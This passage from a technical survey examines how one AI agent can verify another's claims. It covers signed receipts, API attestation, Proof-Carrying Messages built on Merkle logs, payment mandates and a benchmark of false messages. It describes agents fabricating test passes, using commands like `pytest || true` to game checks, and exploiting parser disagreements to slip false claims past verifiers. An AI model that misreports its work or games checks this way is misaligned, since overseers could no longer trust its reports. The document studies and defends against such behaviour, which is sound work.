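The developer accepted a claimed success only if the tag was valid, the time fell within the right round and no other agent had submitted the same tag. All 53 recorded successes met these conditions, but this is little evidence of honesty because a claim without a valid receipt could not have entered the record. The developer does not say how many claims failed the check, but writes that the receipts caught less fabrication than expected and that most agents that failed admitted it.

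The receipts were more useful for confirming true reports that looked false. One model reported a success but logged only one request, although finding and then using the tool takes at least two. Its copy of the response also had formatting errors that made it invalid JSON. The receipt's tag still matched the original data, which confirmed the success despite the incorrect log.

Signed receipts did not help with false reports of failure. When the tool was at an unusual address, none of eight agents found it, and five stated that the site had no such tool. If an agent never reached the tool, there is no receipt to check its claim against. A release agent would have the same difficulty checking a coding agent's claim that "there are no tests for this module", unless it also received a record of where the coding agent had looked.

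The tag also did not cover the caller's identity, only the response and the time, so an agent with two responses could have given one to another agent that had failed. Including the caller's identifier in the signed data would prevent this.

### AEX: the model API's issuer signs

The third possible signer is the model's provider, or a gateway in front of the model. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an addition to existing model APIs in which this signer, the issuer, signs a statement linking a request to its reply. The client asks for this attestation in its request. The issuer puts the request and the reply into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order do not affect the hashes, then hashes both and signs the pair. The client recomputes the hashes from what it sent and received.

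Model APIs often send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it, which creates an opportunity to cut it short. "All tests pass except the three I skipped" becomes a false report if the connection ends after the third word. AEX protects against this with a chain of hashes. The chain starts from the hash of the request, and each new piece updates it:

chain(i) = SHA-256(chain(i − 1) ‖ hash of piece i and its position)

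The issuer signs the final value, which would be different if any piece of the reply were removed, changed or reordered. If the final signature never arrives, the client can detect that the reply may be incomplete. The issuer can also sign intermediate values so the client can verify which part of an interrupted reply is authentic.

Requests and replies often pass through other companies' software, which may add instructions or remove confidential text. AEX requires each trusted intermediary that changes a request to sign a step containing the request's hashes before and after the change. The steps must form an unbroken chain from the request the client sent to the one the issuer says it executed. Replies have a similar chain. A client can distinguish a declared change from tampering, but it may not be able to see what changed. A trusted gateway could change "3 failed" to "0 failed" and sign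 that step, and the chain would still be valid.

An AEX attestation can show which tool call a model made and what output it received, but not whether the output is real. For example, if a model asks to run the full test suite, its reply contains the tool call, so the attestation can show that the model asked. The runtime runs the command and sends the output to the model in the next request. The next attestation shows that the model received "214 passed" and answered "all tests pass". If the runtime invented the output, both attestations are still genuine, because the issuer did not observe the tests. The attestations would expose an operator who altered the model's words afterwards, which a runtime receipt cannot do.

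A dishonest issuer can sign a false pair, and the only defence Guan offers is choosing which issuers to trust. An attestation also does not prove which model produced the reply. An issuer may decline to provide an attestation, but if the client marks it as required, a compliant service must return an error instead of an unsigned reply. The operator receives the attestations and can still withhold them.

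Guan tested AEX on one computer with a simulated model. All 100 timed runs verified correctly, and verification typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds. The test shows that the protocol can be implemented with little computing time, but not that different companies' software would work together.

Some providers already sign parts of their models' replies for the narrower purpose of confirming that their own model wrote what a client sends back in a later request. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks, and Google signs reasoning and tool calls from Gemini 3. Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing. Third parties cannot verify these signatures, so a release agent at another company could not use them to check what the coding agent's model had asked for.

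## Messages that carry log records as proof

To use a receipt, the release agent must know exactly what the claim "all tests pass" means, whether the receipt is about the same event, and who wrote the receipt. The receipt systems above leave the receiver to work out some of this. Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), which Ghosh published in October 2026, appears to be the most fully specified format for sending claims and evidence together. It fixes the message layout, the types of claim, and the test each claim must meet. The evidence consists of records from a log that the coding agent cannot write to, so the sender needs a way to show that a record is in the log without sending the whole log.

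### Merkle logs and inclusion proofs

An append-only log is a list whose operator may add records but not change or remove them. A Merkle log combines the hashes of all the records into a single hash, which makes it possible to detect if the operator breaks that rule. In *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define the version that PCM uses. They designed it for public logs of website certificates, which let domain owners spot wrongly issued certificates.

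Suppose the log holds eight records of the coding agent's work, and record 6 is the result of the test run. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains:

```
                    root
               /            \
       [H1234]                 H5678
       /     \                /     \
   H12         H34         H56        [H78]
  /  \        /  \        /  \        /  \
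H1    H2    H3    H4   [H5]   H6    H7    H8
```

To show that record 6 is in the log, the operator supplies the three hashes in brackets. These are the inclusion proof. The release agent hashes record 6 itself, which gives H6, and then computes

H56 = SHA-256(1 ‖ H5 ‖ H6)

H5678 = SHA-256(1 ‖ H56 ‖ H78)

root = SHA-256(1 ‖ H1234 ‖ H5678)

If the last value equals the root the operator signed, record 6 is in the log at that position. Changing one character of the record would change H6 and every hash above it, and nobody knows a practical way to find other hashes that lead to the same root. The 1 is a marker byte. Records get a 0 instead, so nobody can pass off a pair of joined hashes as a record.

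Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of records the log can hold. Twenty 32-byte hashes, or 640 bytes in total, are enough for a log of 1,048,576 records. Sending the hash of every record in that log would take over 32 megabytes.

The operator signs a checkpoint containing the root, the log's name and the number of records, which commits it to the whole history up to that point. Deleting a record from a Merkle log changes the root, whereas a service that signs receipts one at a time can delete one without a trace. Someone who saved the root of the first four records, H1234, needs only H5678 to confirm that the eight-record log still begins with the same four.

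This protection works only if people keep old checkpoints, as transparency.dev's guide to these logs, *Verifiable data structures*, advises. Laurie and colleagues also warn that a dishonest log can show different histories to different clients. A PCM receiver would not detect either problem on its own, because it checks each claim's evidence only against the checkpoint that comes with it. It can, however, require signatures from witnesses, outside parties that sign a checkpoint only if it is consistent with every earlier one they have seen.

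None of this makes a record true. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* notes that "[l]ies can also be recorded in logs." If the coding agent could write record 6 itself, a valid inclusion proof would show only that the agent had reported a pass.

### From test run to signed message

In PCM, a separate service called the signer keeps the log and holds all the keys. Another service, the executor, runs commands on the agent's behalf. A claim about the tests comes together in five steps:

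1. The coding agent asks to run `pytest tests`. The signer checks the request against its policy and records the decision to allow it.
2. The executor runs the command and reports the result to the signer over its own authenticated connection. The signer records the result and marks it as the executor's.
3. The signer issues a checkpoint that covers both records.
4. The coding agent fetches the two records with their inclusion proofs and attaches them to its claim.
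5. The coding agent asks the signer to sign the message. The signer refuses if the message names anyone else as the sender. Otherwise it adds an identifier, the time and a random number, and signs the whole message, including the evidence.

In simplified form, the release agent receives this:

```
{
  "id": "0ac6...", "ts": "10:04:12", "nonce": "705e...",
  "from": "coding-agent, run 31",
  "to": "release-agent",
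  "intent": {"type": "release.request", "args": {"commit": "9f2c..."}},
  "claims": [{
    "type": "tests_passed",
    "args": {"suite": "pytest tests"},
    "evidence": {
      "checkpoint": "payments-log, 8 records, root 42c8..., signature",
      "records": [
        {"record 5": "decision: allow call 17, tool Bash",
         "salt": "b1d0...", "args": {"command": "pytest tests"},
         "proof": ["H6", "H78", "H1234"]},
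        {"record 6": "result of call 17: ok, source gateway, tier T2",
         "proof": ["H5", "H78", "H1234"]}
      ]
    }
  }],
  "sig": "..."
}
```

The intent is what the sender wants to do, here to publish a version of the library, and the claims are its reasons for the receiver to agree. A message can also carry a chain of permissions that starts from a person's approval. The signer doesn't check the claims when it signs. Its signature shows which agent sent the message and prevents anyone from swapping the evidence afterwards.

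Record 5 doesn't contain the command in readable form. The signer stores a commitment instead:

commitment = HMAC(salt, SHA-256(tool name and arguments))

The salt is a random 32-byte value that the signer gives only to the agent that made the call. Without it, anyone could hash a list of likely commands and look for a match. To support its claim, the coding agent reveals the salt and the arguments of this one call, and the release agent recomputes the hash. The coding agent's other commands, some of which may contain passwords, stay hidden.

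### What the release agent checks

The release agent's software can check a message without a network connection, using the signer's public key, which it obtained in advance. It first checks the message's layout and signature, and stops if either is wrong. It then confirms that the message is addressed to the release agent and has not been accepted before. By default, it refuses messages more than five minutes old. It also refuses any message signed before its list of past messages began, so an attacker cannot resend an old message after a restart.

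For the test claim, the software then checks that

- each inclusion proof leads to the root in the checkpoint, and the checkpoint comes from the log whose key signed the message;
- both records belong to the coding agent's own session, so the agent cannot borrow another agent's pass;
- the revealed command matches the commitment;
- the tool was a shell, and the command is identical to the one in the claim;
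- the result refers to that same call, reports success and has the signer's mark for an executor.

The software recognises a shell by looking up the tool's name in a fixed table that lists eight shell names. A coding agent therefore can't make a harmless tool count as a shell by giving it an argument called `command`. The table is part of the protocol because, in an earlier draft, each installation derived its own, so installing an add-on could change the verdict on a message already sent.

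### Proven, unproven and failed

Each claim gets one of three results:

| Result | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | The evidence is valid, and a record written by someone other than the agent shows what the claim states | The executor ran `pytest tests` and it succeeded |
| Unproven | The claim has no evidence, rests on a self-report, or has evidence that cannot settle it | The coding agent ran the tests in its own shell |
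| Failed | The claim breaks the format's rules, the evidence is invalid, or the records do not show what the claim states | The executor ran `pytest tests` and it failed |

With only two results, a receiver would have to either treat an honest agent that ran its own tests as a liar or take its word.

Self-reports can never prove a claim, however many of them the agent logs. When the coding agent runs the tests in its own shell, it reports the result to the signer, which records the report with the mark T1. The record's inclusion proof is as valid as any other, but the agent can log a false pass as easily as a true one, so the record's presence in the log is not evidence that the tests passed. Only results from an executor or a gateway get the mark T2, which `tests_passed` requires. The signer sets the mark according to which party connected to it, in a field that the reporting party cannot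 write, so an agent cannot change the mark by adding "tier: T2" to the text of its report.

The three results give a dishonest sender a reason to withhold evidence. If the tests failed, a claim that they passed is judged failed when the sender attaches the executor's record, but only unproven when the sender attaches nothing. An unproven claim should therefore not count in the sender's favour. Ghosh does prevent a similar evasion for claims that break the format's rules. The verifier checks the wording before it looks for evidence, so leaving out the evidence doesn't help the sender.

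Each message gets one of three verdicts, "accept", "accept-unproven" or "reject". A release agent that blocks only rejected messages would publish the library after an "accept-unproven" verdict, relying on the coding agent's unproven claim. In strict mode, a receiver can list `tests_passed` as a required claim and reject any message without proof of it. But any proven claim of that type meets the requirement, even one about `pytest tests/one_file.py`, so the release agent still has to check that the command is the one it expected.

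### A test command that always succeeds

If the coding agent sends the executor the command `pytest || true`, the shell runs `true` whenever `pytest` fails. Since `true` does nothing and exits with zero, the whole line exits with zero whether or not the tests pass. The executor accurately reports that the command succeeded, the signer records it, and every hash and signature is valid.

Every record is accurate, so stronger cryptography would not help. The error is in inferring "the tests passed" from "this command exited with zero". That inference is part of the claim's definition, so the definition has to be as exact as the signature. Otherwise a sender can satisfy the definition without doing what the receiver thinks it requires.

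Ghosh restricts what can count as a test command:

- It must consist of plain words, without any of the characters that a shell may treat specially, such as `;`, `|`, `&`, `$` and `#`.
- It must begin with one of 42 listed test runners, such as `pytest`, `go test` or `npm test`. The program `./pytest` does not qualify, since it could be any file with that name.
- It must not just ask for help, a version number or a list of tests. The ban includes abbreviations, because some runners accept `--co` for `--collect-only`, which lists the tests without running them.

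Under these rules, a claim about `pytest || true` fails whatever evidence comes with it.

An earlier draft used a standard Python routine to split up the command and interpret shell syntax instead of banning it. This failed on the line `pytest -q tests/x.py#|| true`. The routine treated the `#` as the start of a comment and ignored the rest. A shell treats a `#` in the middle of a word as an ordinary character, so it also runs `|| true`. Banning every character that the routine and a shell could interpret differently removes the problem, and the verifier doesn't have to identify the executor's shell.

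Even a command that meets all three conditions may test nothing. `go test -run NONE` selects no tests and exits with zero, and `mvn test -DskipTests` skips the tests. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's configuration file assigns to it, and the coding agent may be able to edit that file. A proven `tests_passed` claim therefore means only that the executor ran this exact command and it exited with zero. Ghosh requires receivers to compare the command with a list of their own. In version 0.1, the claim also has no field for the commit, so a proven result doesn't identify the code tested. In the message above, the commit appears only in the request.

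### Approvals, hosts and files

PCM 0.1 has three other claim types, and their rules also separate an event from things that resemble it.

The claim `approved_by` means that a named person approved something. Because agents name their own calls, the coding agent has to attach three linked records rather than Alice's approval alone: her approval, the request she answered, and the decision that names the tool. Even then, her approval could be for something else. In Ghosh's tests, a receiver that acted on the verdict alone accepted the approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one. The sender can now state that the approval covers the present request, and the verifier then compares the approval with that request. If a receiver requires an approval, only one that covers the request meets the requirement.

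The claim `reached_host` means that the agent contacted a given server. The evidence must be a network monitor's record of a connection or an executor's record of a successful fetch. A record of an attempt to connect is not enough, because the attempt may have failed. This rule is too strict when the server replies "page not found". The reply shows that the agent reached the server, but the executor records it as an error, so a true claim fails if the agent relies on that record.

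For `file_written`, the records must show that an executor wrote content with the stated hash to the stated path. The path must be complete, because `work/a.txt` could refer to different files depending on the starting folder. A receiver that has the file can also hash it and compare the result with the stated hash, which is more direct than relying on any record.

### Two verifiers, one verdict

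If the release agent accepts a message that an auditor's software later rejects, at least one of them has read the message differently from how Ghosh intended. An attacker can exploit such differences by looking for the receiver with the most lenient software. These differences also hurt honest senders, who can't know in advance whether a receiver will accept their evidence. Ghosh therefore treats agreement between verifiers as a security requirement. Agreement is hard to achieve because the checks depend on numbers, web addresses, file paths and commands, which widely used libraries read in different ways.

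For example, some software reads the `0127` in the address `0127.0.0.1` as base 8 because of the leading zero, which makes the address 87.0.0.1. macOS ignores the zero and connects to 127.0.0.1, the computer's address for itself. In one test, an executor on macOS fetched `0127.0.0.1`. The verifier read the address in base 8 and accepted the false claim that the agent had reached 87.0.0.1.

Other disagreements came from more ordinary data. The number `1e400` is too large for the usual number format, so one JSON reader turned it into infinity and another reported an error. Inputs of this kind led two verifiers to disagree about five of 879 messages. Python treats `true` and `1` as equal, so a verifier that used Python's comparison would accept an approval of `true` as an approval of `1`, and vice versa. Even two releases of Python handled the brackets in one web address differently, so the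 same message received different verdicts.

Ghosh's remedy is to use a value only if it is in a simple form that all the known readers interpret the same way. An IPv4 address, for instance, must be four decimal numbers without leading zeros. If a value records a past event, such as an address that the executor fetched, the sender cannot rewrite it, so the claim counts as unproven when the form is unclear. A sender that writes a test command or file path into the claim could have used the simple form, so the claim counts as failed if that value breaks the rules.

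Like AEX, PCM puts each message into a standard form, with sorted field names and a single way of writing each number, before hashing or signing it.

Strict checking rejects some honest requests. For example, a request for an amount of `12000.0` fails because the format requires `12000`. Strictness still seems right, because the sender can usually correct the request and try again, whereas the receiver may not be able to undo a payment or a release.

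Ghosh published 187 test cases with expected verdicts to help other developers match the intended readings. After the fixes, two verifiers that share no code agreed on all 926 messages in the benchmark. However, both come from the same project, so a misunderstanding of a field could affect both.

### Size, time and waiting

A message with one claim typically takes up 4.2 to 6.1 KB. A test claim is at the low end, about nine times the size of the same message without proof. An approval is at the high end because it needs more records. A message with three claims takes up about 11.7 KB, which Ghosh estimates is roughly 3,000 tokens of model input. But the model never has to read the evidence, because ordinary code can check it and pass on only the claim and the result. The proofs grow slowly as the log gets longer. In a log of a million records, the two proofs for a test claim would take up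 1,280 bytes, or about 1.8 KB written as text.

Verifying a message takes about a millisecond. Sending one takes the coding agent longer, because it cannot attach a record until a checkpoint covers it, and the signer issues at most one checkpoint per second. A one-second wait hardly matters after a three-hour test suite, but in a chain of 300 short messages, each about something that has just happened, the waits would add up to five minutes.

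These figures leave out the largest expense, running the signer and the executor. The executor needs an environment where the tests work, including any credentials they require, and it has to handle every command that the agent may later need proof of. A company that already runs its tests on a separate build service has much of this in place.

### The signer, its key and the executor

The release agent now has to trust the signer instead of the coding agent's model, its prompt or the code that plans its work. Whoever controls the signer can invent a test run, add it to the log and issue a checkpoint that covers it. The release agent would not detect this, because it can check only what the signer recorded, not whether the record is correct.

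A stolen key is almost as damaging, because in version 0.1 the same key signs messages, permissions and checkpoints. A receiver that learns of the theft can remove the key from its trusted list, after which everything signed with it fails verification. The receiver also has to recheck everything it has accepted since the key leaked.

Witnesses reduce only part of this risk. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, a witness's signature means that the root belongs to the largest consistent version of the log that the witness has seen. A thief who rewrites old records will therefore have trouble getting signatures for the new version. But if a signer adds a false record to the end of the log, the history stays consistent and witnesses will sign the new root. Witnesses also don't sign messages or permissions, so a thief can still forge those.

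The release agent also depends on the executor to run the command it was given, report the real exit code and record the right tool name. If an executor recorded a web request under the name "Bash", a successful request could count as a passing test suite. Ghosh forbids such mislabeling, but receivers cannot yet specify which executors they trust for each kind of tool.

Inside one company, the release team could run the signer and the executor on machines that the coding agent cannot control. The arrangement is weaker between companies because the coding agent's operator can forge a proof if it runs both services, just as it could with the receipt proxy that Maxwell describes. The release agent's company then has to decide whether to trust the other company's services or insist that a third party run them. Using a third party is also risky because, as Valsorda points out, trusting an operator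 also means trusting its security practices and whoever controls it in the future.

So far, there is little practical experience to inform that decision. In Ghosh's benchmark, the signer and the executor ran in a single process, so the tests did not cover the separation that the guarantees depend on. The rules for carrying PCM messages over A2A and MCP are still drafts, and the A2A gateway in the reference software forwards PCM messages without verifying them.

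## What existing agent protocols let a receiver check

PCM is new, so a release agent today is more likely to receive its messages over a protocol that companies have already deployed. Several of these protocols use signatures or logs. What the release agent can learn from them depends on what each signature covers and who holds the key. Payment protocols also supply evidence that a person permitted an action, which a test record can't provide.

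### A2A and MCP

An agent that uses A2A publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file at a standard address on its website. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, which include the agent's name and version, the addresses where it accepts messages, and its skills. In A2A 1.0, the card's owner can sign it. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the signer first puts the card into a standard form, and the signature identifies a key and gives a web address for fetching it.

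An impostor could write a card in the coding agent's name, sign it with a new key and give the address of that key. The signature would be valid, so the release agent needs its own list of acceptable signers, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out. It also needs a rule for unsigned cards, because signing is optional.

A signed card can show that the coding agent's owner advertises it as able to run tests, but not that the agent ran them this morning. The signature also doesn't cover the agent's messages. A2A was designed to let agents cooperate without sharing their plans or tool implementations. That suits companies that want to keep their systems private, but any evidence about a test run has to be sent as extra content.

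MCP usually connects an agent to a tool server rather than to another agent. If the test service runs an MCP server, the release agent can request the result from it directly over an authenticated connection. If the coding agent requests the result and passes it on, the release agent is again relying on the coding agent to report it accurately.

### Signed web requests and SCITT receipts

RFC 9421, a 2024 Internet Engineering Task Force standard, defines how to sign a single web request. In the setup Ghosh examines, the sender signs the request's method, its destination and a hash of its body. The receiver rejects signatures more than 300 seconds old and stores the random number from each recent request to detect repeats. Visa's protocol for shopping agents and ANP, a protocol for messages between agents, both build on this standard.

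The release agent can tell from such a signature that the coding agent recently sent this exact request to this address. But the coding agent or its platform holds the key, so the signature is not evidence that the tests passed. According to Ghosh, ANP's specification warns that authenticating a sender does not establish its business authority.

SCITT applies the kind of log used for website certificates to signed statements about software. In 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force published the SCITT architecture as RFC 9943 and the receipt format as RFC 9942. Someone signs a statement and submits it to a log, which returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. A receiver can use this proof to confirm that the statement is in the log.

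SCITT does not specify what a statement must contain to support a given claim, and it does not distinguish an agent's own report from an independent record. The coding agent could therefore attach a valid receipt for its own unsupported statement or for a different test run, and the release agent would detect the problem only if its software made additional checks.

### Mandates: what a person agreed to buy

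AP2 is an open protocol for purchases by agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and tells implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker.

AP2 records permission in mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, and a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase made while the user is away goes through these steps:

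1. The shopping agent drafts two open mandates. One lists the acceptable items and merchants, and the other limits the payment.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen controlled by ordinary code, shows the user these conditions. Once the user agrees, it signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs its contents and price.
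4. The agent signs two closed mandates, which contain hashes of the signed cart and of the open mandates.
5. The merchant checks the cart against the user's conditions, and the companies that handle the payment check the amount and the payee. They must do this in ordinary code.
6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts recording success or an error.

In the documentation's example, the open mandate allows up to $200 for a pair of limited-edition trainers and expires after an hour, and the closed mandate is for $199. If the user is present, they approve the finished cart directly, without an open mandate. Older descriptions of AP2 refer to "Intent" and "Cart" mandates, which version 0.2 replaced.

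How much a merchant can conclude from a mandate depends on who signed it. AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign on the user's behalf, as in the documentation's sample mandates. The merchant then has to trust that company to have shown the user the right conditions and obtained their agreement.

Mastercard's open-source *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, still a draft at version 0.1, adds a step at the start of the chain. The card issuer vouches for the user's key, the user signs the limits, and the agent signs the purchase. Pico (2026), in *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills*, notes that such a chain proves the cardholder authorised the agent, but not that the agent can be trusted. Pico is promoting a product to fill that gap, but the distinction is correct. In the running example, a manager's signed approval would show that the release agent may publish the library, but it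 would be equally valid if the tests had failed.

AP2's receipts go beyond permission. The merchant signs a statement that it accepted or rejected the checkout, so the receipt is an independent record of one kind of action. In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hash of the signed cart and confirm that each receipt refers to the right closed mandate. The merchant may also keep its own copies of the checkout records, which would prevent a dishonest agent from hiding them. AP2 defines no records for test runs or files, so it doesn't help a receiver check claims about them.

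A spending limit can also allow more than the user expects. The $200 limit in the example applies to a single payment, so a compromised agent might sign two closed mandates for $199 each. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting a second mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but this rule depends on the agent's compliance, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. AP2 also defines a budget condition that limits total spending across repeated payments, but it works only if somebody keeps a running total.

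### Passing on a $200 refund approval

Agents often divide a job among themselves, so they also have to pass on permission. AP2 0.2 leaves delegation between agents out of its scope. PCM covers it with grants. A grant is a signed record that a named agent may make one type of request, under stated conditions, until a stated time.

In Ghosh's main example, Alice lets an agent request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour, and doesn't allow the agent to pass this permission on. Suppose that she does allow it, and that the agent, which handles customer support, passes it to a refund agent with a limit of $100. There are then two grants:

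| | First grant | Second grant |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Alice | Support agent |
| Given to | Support agent | Refund agent |
| Amount | At most $200 | At most $100 |
| Order | Exactly 81 | Exactly 81 |
| Expires | 15:00 | 14:30 |
| May be passed on | Yes | No |
| Parent | None | Hash of the first grant |

The PCM signer creates the first grant only after Alice has approved its exact terms. She may not approve a grant for herself or her own agent. One approval should produce only one grant, and the grant can last at most 24 hours.

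Before signing the second grant, the signer checks that it is no wider than the first. The rule is that every condition in the first grant must follow from some condition on the same field in the second. Here, "at most $100" implies "at most $200", and "exactly 81" implies itself. Let S₁ be the set of requests that meet the first grant's conditions and S₂ the set that meet the second's. The rule guarantees that

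S₂ ⊆ S₁

The same relation holds at every later step, so no chain of grants, however long, can permit a request outside Alice's conditions. The receiver also rechecks the whole chain. Ghosh simulated a faulty signer by signing 11 invalid grants with the genuine key, and the receiver's checks caught all of them.

The rule gives these results:

- The refund agent asks for $80 on order 81. The request satisfies both grants and passes.
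- The refund agent asks for $120. Alice's limit would allow it, but the second grant's limit doesn't, so the request fails. The support agent could still make the same request using only the first grant.
- The support agent tries to pass on a limit of $250. The signer refuses.
- The support agent passes on a limit of $50 but leaves out the order number. The signer refuses this too, because the refund agent could otherwise use the permission on any order.
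- The support agent replaces "exactly 81" with "at least 81 and at most 81". The signer refuses even though the meaning is the same.

The last refusal is a deliberate trade-off. The software compares conditions one at a time using a fixed table, and neither "at least 81" nor "at most 81" implies "exactly 81" by itself. A more powerful checker could recognise that together they imply it, but Ghosh wanted a check simple enough for every implementation to give the same answer.

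Like the payment limit in AP2's example, the grant restricts each request separately. The refund agent could request $80 in each of three new messages, and all three would pass although they add up to $240. PCM's replay protection stops only a second copy of the same message. The service that pays the refunds therefore has to keep its own total, or the grant needs a condition that ties it to a unique request number, so that the service can reject a second use.

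Alice also can't withdraw a grant in version 0.1. If she learns at 14:10 that the refund agent has been compromised, its permission remains valid until 14:30 unless the receiver blocks the agent in some other way.

The user doesn't sign anything herself, so a dishonest signer could invent her approval. AP2 permits signing with a key that only the user controls, which would prevent this.

### The PCM-Lies benchmark

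Ghosh built a benchmark called PCM-Lies to measure how many false messages a receiver would accept under each protocol. It contains 926 messages based on real test runs, web requests, file writes and recorded approvals. Ghosh labelled each one by what had happened, without using any verifier's verdict.

Of these messages, 712 are false and fall into 16 classes. Some report a test run that never took place or describe a failed one as a success. Others use another agent's records, a forged signature, an expired grant, or a web address that different programs read differently. The remaining 214 messages consist of

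- 83 ordinary honest messages;
- 60 copies of honest messages with the evidence removed;
- 36 true claims backed only by the agent's own report;
- 35 true messages that use unusual spellings or number formats.

For the existing protocols, Ghosh wrote programs that perform the checks each specification describes. MCP was not among them, but Ghosh expects it to perform like plain A2A on these claims. The main results were:

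| Checks the receiver makes | False messages accepted (of 712) | What the checks mainly caught |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, with or without a signed card | 712 (100%) | Nothing |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | 682 (96%) | 30 of the 50 replays |
| SCITT receipts | 550 (77%) | Altered records and records missing from the log |
| Verifiable Intent | 509 (71%) | False approvals and grants |
| AP2 | 504 (71%) | False approvals and grants |
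| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 (51%) | A combination of the above |
| PCM | 10 (1.4%) | Everything except some outdated records |

PCM rejected 626 of the false messages and marked 76 as "accept-unproven". It accepted ten, which cited genuine records of events that later changes had undone.

PCM accepted 69 of the 83 ordinary honest messages, fewer than most of the alternatives. A2A, RFC 9421 and SCITT accepted all 83, while AP2 and Verifiable Intent accepted 67. PCM marked 12 messages as unproven and rejected two. The 12 contained real approvals, but the senders had not stated, as the receiver's rules required, that the approval covered the current request. The two rejections came from PCM's strict treatment of "page not found" replies.

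When 60 honest messages had their evidence removed, PCM marked all of them as unproven. Of the 35 true messages with unusual formats, it accepted five, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 18. Some senders could have avoided the problem by writing a number or an address in the standard form.

Before the first run, Ghosh set four hypotheses, each with a threshold for success:

| Hypothesis | Result | Outcome |
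|---|---|---|
| PCM accepts no false messages | It accepted 10 of 712 | Failed |
| PCM proves at least 99% of honest claims that have independent evidence | It proved 76 of 78 (97.4%) | Failed |
| Claims backed only by self-reports stay unproven | All 72 did | Held |
| Two separately written verifiers agree | They agreed on all 926 messages | Held |

After the first run, Ghosh moved four honest web requests with unusual numeric addresses out of the ordinary honest group, so that the test would measure only senders who follow the specification. Without this change, the second hypothesis might have failed by a wider margin.

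### How far to trust the comparison

Ghosh designed both the benchmark and PCM, and also chose the classes of false message. Ghosh reports much of what readers need to judge how this affected the results, including changes made after the first run.

The setup determined some of the scores. The plain A2A receiver performs no checks, so it would have accepted any 712 messages. Of the false messages, 450 concern tests, web hosts and files, which no payment mandate covers, so AP2 and Verifiable Intent had to accept them all. Their totals of 504 and 509 mostly reflect how many such messages Ghosh included.

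The other 262 false messages concern approvals or grants, which are closer to what mandates are for. AP2 accepted 54 of these (21%), Verifiable Intent accepted 59 (23%) and PCM accepted none. But the AP2 model rejected 63 false approvals only because the messages lacked details it needed. Ghosh's best estimate is that a faithful AP2 implementation would accept 553 false messages in total, which implies 103 of these 262 (39%). PCM therefore still does better on questions of permission, but by much less than the overall totals suggest.

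AP2's model caught every grant that an agent had widened while passing it on, but it also rejected eight grants that agents had passed on correctly, because AP2 0.2 does not support delegation. Rejecting all delegated grants would catch every widened one, so this result is weak evidence that AP2 can detect widening.

The figure of ten comes from PCM's second run of the benchmark. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages (3.3%), and 13 of those had nothing to do with outdated records. Ghosh then corrected the protocol, added 47 messages to test the corrections and ran the benchmark again. The first result is a better guide to how PCM would handle attacks it hasn't been adjusted for, although Ghosh also devised the attacks in that run.

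How the receiver treats unproven messages matters more than either of these figures. If the release agent acted on every message that PCM doesn't reject, it would act on 86 of the 712 false ones, or 12%. The existing protocols have no "unproven" category, so the comparison assumes that PCM users follow the advice not to rely on unproven claims.

The models of the rival protocols add further uncertainty because Ghosh built them from specifications and did not run the protocols' own software. For instance, the modeled RFC 9421 receiver missed ten replays because it kept its list of past messages in memory and lost it on restarting. A company could avoid this by saving the list to disk.

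According to Ghosh, *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) identified 11 vulnerabilities in the A2A specification, including one in which an agent's identity is lost as a task passes through several agents. These findings support the view that A2A needs additional protection when agents delegate work, but they aren't a test of PCM's results.

The benchmark therefore can't show that PCM is fifty times safer than AP2, or how often either would fail in real use. A more useful result is that AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 combined still accepted 365 false messages, including all 36 that rested only on an agent's false report about itself. Ghosh concludes that they lack a rule tying each claim to a record written by someone other than the sender. This conclusion doesn't depend on the mix of messages, because none of the three specifications contains such a rule for test results.

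A company could add that rule without adopting PCM. Its test service could sign each result in the in-toto format and register it in a SCITT log. The release agent's software would then accept a result only if the test service had signed it and it named the expected command and commit. An HTTP signature could identify the coding agent, and a signed approval could show that a manager had authorised the release. The company would have to write and test its own rules for matching claims to records. Such rules are difficult to get right, as shown by the 13 false messages that passed PCM's first run for reasons other than age.

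## Proving which software, hardware or model ran

A rule that accepts any result signed by the test service is reliable only if the service's software is. Inside one company, the release team can install that software itself. But if the coding agent's company operates the service, it could install a version that signs a pass for every run. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which software a machine has loaded, and relies on the machine's processor to report it. Other methods check which language model wrote a reply and need no special processor.

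### How a processor reports its software

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the machine can read a program's memory and change what the program does. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area inside a processor that prevents this. The processor encrypts the memory of whatever runs there and keeps out the operating system and the machine's operator. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine this way.

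Suppose the coding agent's company runs its test service in a TEE. The release agent's company can check it as follows:

1. When the service starts, the processor hashes the software before running it. This hash is the software measurement.
2. A verifier that the release agent trusts sends the machine a nonce, which is a random number used only once.
3. The processor signs the software measurement and the nonce with a private key that never leaves the chip.
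4. The verifier checks the signature, and uses a certificate from the chip's manufacturer to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The verifier compares the software measurement with its reference values, which are the hashes of the versions it accepts.
6. The verifier signs a result, and the release agent uses it to decide whether to accept the service's test records.

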